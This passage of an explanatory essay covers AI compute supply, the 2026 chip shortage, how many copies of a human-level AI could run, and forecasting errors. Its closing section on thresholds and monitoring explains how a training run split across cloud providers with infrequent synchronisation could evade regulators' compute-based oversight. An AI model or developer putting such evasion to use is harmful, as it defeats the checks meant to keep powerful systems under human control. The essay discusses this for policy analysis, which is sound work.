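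The price of running a copy affects how many a developer would want. Moonshot AI charged $4 per million tokens written by Kimi K2.6, so a copy writing 50 tokens a second would cost about 72 cents an hour, plus the charge for what it reads. A system a thousand times as expensive would cost $720 an hour, more than employers pay for almost any kind of work. If the cost fell threefold a year, as training requirements have, it would reach $80 in two years.

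### Chips that already have work

In Sandberg's software-limited case, hardware is plentiful when the first human-level AI arrives. In 2026, however, AI chips are expensive and in heavy use. Epoch AI estimated in May that the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI every day could demand between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second at current prices. The lower figure assumes that they all use AI as heavily as Meta's employees do, and the higher figure assumes that they all use as much as Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers.

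Token use at Google and across the industry had been growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size had been growing 3.4-fold. If both trends continue, demand will rise about 2.9-fold a year relative to supply. Starting from 200 million tokens a second, demand would exceed the capacity of the world's Blackwell chips in about ten months for 128,000-token prompts and in about three years for 25,000-token prompts. These estimates are rough because nobody outside the companies knows how many of today's tokens come from large models.

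There were clear signs of a compute shortage in 2026. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that Anthropic made its subscribers' usage limits run out faster at peak hours. OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora, while use of its coding assistant surged. According to Epoch AI, chip rental prices had risen about 30 percent by May, and its *Our latest work* (2026) reports that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November.

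Benedict Evans expects the shortage to pass. His *Ways to think about token pricing* argues that a trillion dollars or more of data-centre investment is coming, and that the shortage in early 2026 came from just one use, software development. But human-level AI would be useful in almost every office job, so it would probably create a new shortage.

The shortage makes it less likely that much hardware sits idle, but chips already in use can be switched to other work. Many already run language models, and a developer could load a better model onto them within hours. It wouldn't need permission for the chips it controls, but the five leading developers used less than half of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025, so using the rest would require deals with other companies.

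The training cluster is even easier to switch to running copies of the model. Its chips already run many copies during reinforcement learning to generate attempts at problems, so the software is in place. The copies also don't need fast links between sites, so spreading them over many data centres wastes much less compute than spreading a training run.

Better software can also free up capacity immediately. Epoch AI estimates that speculative decoding alone raises a chip's total output by 1.6 to 2 times. Copies of a human-level AI might find further savings by working on their own code. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post suggested calling this room for improvement a "post-AGI compute overhang", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means roughly human-level AI. But cheaper tokens also attract new uses, which might take up the freed capacity.

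A developer might still run fewer copies than it could, because the same cluster can't run a million AI researchers and all their experiments at full speed. AI 2027 allocates only 6 percent of the company's chips to running AI researchers, because they would soon have more ideas than the company had compute to test. It projects that experiments will use 35 percent by the end of 2027.

The case for a large population of copies is fairly strong if a human-level model needs about as much compute to run as today's models. If it needs a thousand times as much, the first copies will number in the thousands, and their developer will have to take chips away from paying customers to run more.

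### Errors in forecasts

Stein-Perlman argues that forecasts should use the hardware a developer could use, not the world total. Hilbert estimates that the world's computers together matched one brain, at 10^17 nerve impulses a second, in 1999. The first single supercomputer to reach 10^17 operations a second on the standard speed test was Summit, in 2018. If one operation counts as one impulse, the world total was 19 years ahead of the largest machine.

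The gap for training is now much smaller. In 100 days, the chips sold by September 2026 could do about 35 times as much work as the largest run of late 2026 probably used. If the largest runs keep growing 3.6-fold a year, they will reach that level in:

ln 35 / ln 3.6 ≈ 2.8 years

Suppose human-level AI needs exactly as much training compute as all those chips could supply in 100 days. A forecaster who used the world total would conclude that developers already have enough compute, nearly three years before they do. If better algorithms also cut the requirement to a third each year, the error shrinks to about a year and a half.

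Extending the trend in the largest training runs could give a date that is too late. In 2025, OpenAI's final training runs used at most about a quarter of its chips. With a good enough reason, it could have used all of them for one run about four times as large, an increase that normally takes 13 months, although linking distant sites would have reduced the gain somewhat. Developers can also rent more chips quickly, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1.

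The world's total compute is more useful for forecasting how many copies of a human-level model could eventually run. Cloud companies could host the model on their own chips, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models, and the developer would only have to license it.

### Thresholds and monitoring

The difference between total and usable compute also matters to regulators. Rules such as the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold use training compute to identify the most capable models, and large runs are easiest to monitor when they happen in a few large data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) warns that a developer could avoid oversight by dividing a run among several cloud providers, so that each sees only a small job. Low-communication training makes this easier. INTELLECT-1's nodes synchronised only once every 38 minutes, which gives a provider little traffic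 to notice. If volunteers trained a model with no central coordinator, a government would also have no one it could order to stop the run.

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz think fears about decentralized training are overstated. Only around a dozen companies own enough data centres to train a leading model, even across several sites, and those sites are too big to hide. Training runs on volunteers' machines are still far smaller than those for leading models. Reinforcement learning could make monitoring harder, because it can use smaller, more scattered sites.

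A hardware overhang creates another problem for these rules, because training compute doesn't show whether a thousand or a million copies of a human-level model are running. For now, counting chips would help. Kryś and colleagues point out that even when a developer publishes a model's weights, running it at scale takes specialised hardware, most of it in large data centres. But if Byrnes is right that one gaming card could eventually run a human-level system, regulators would have to track millions of privately owned PCs.
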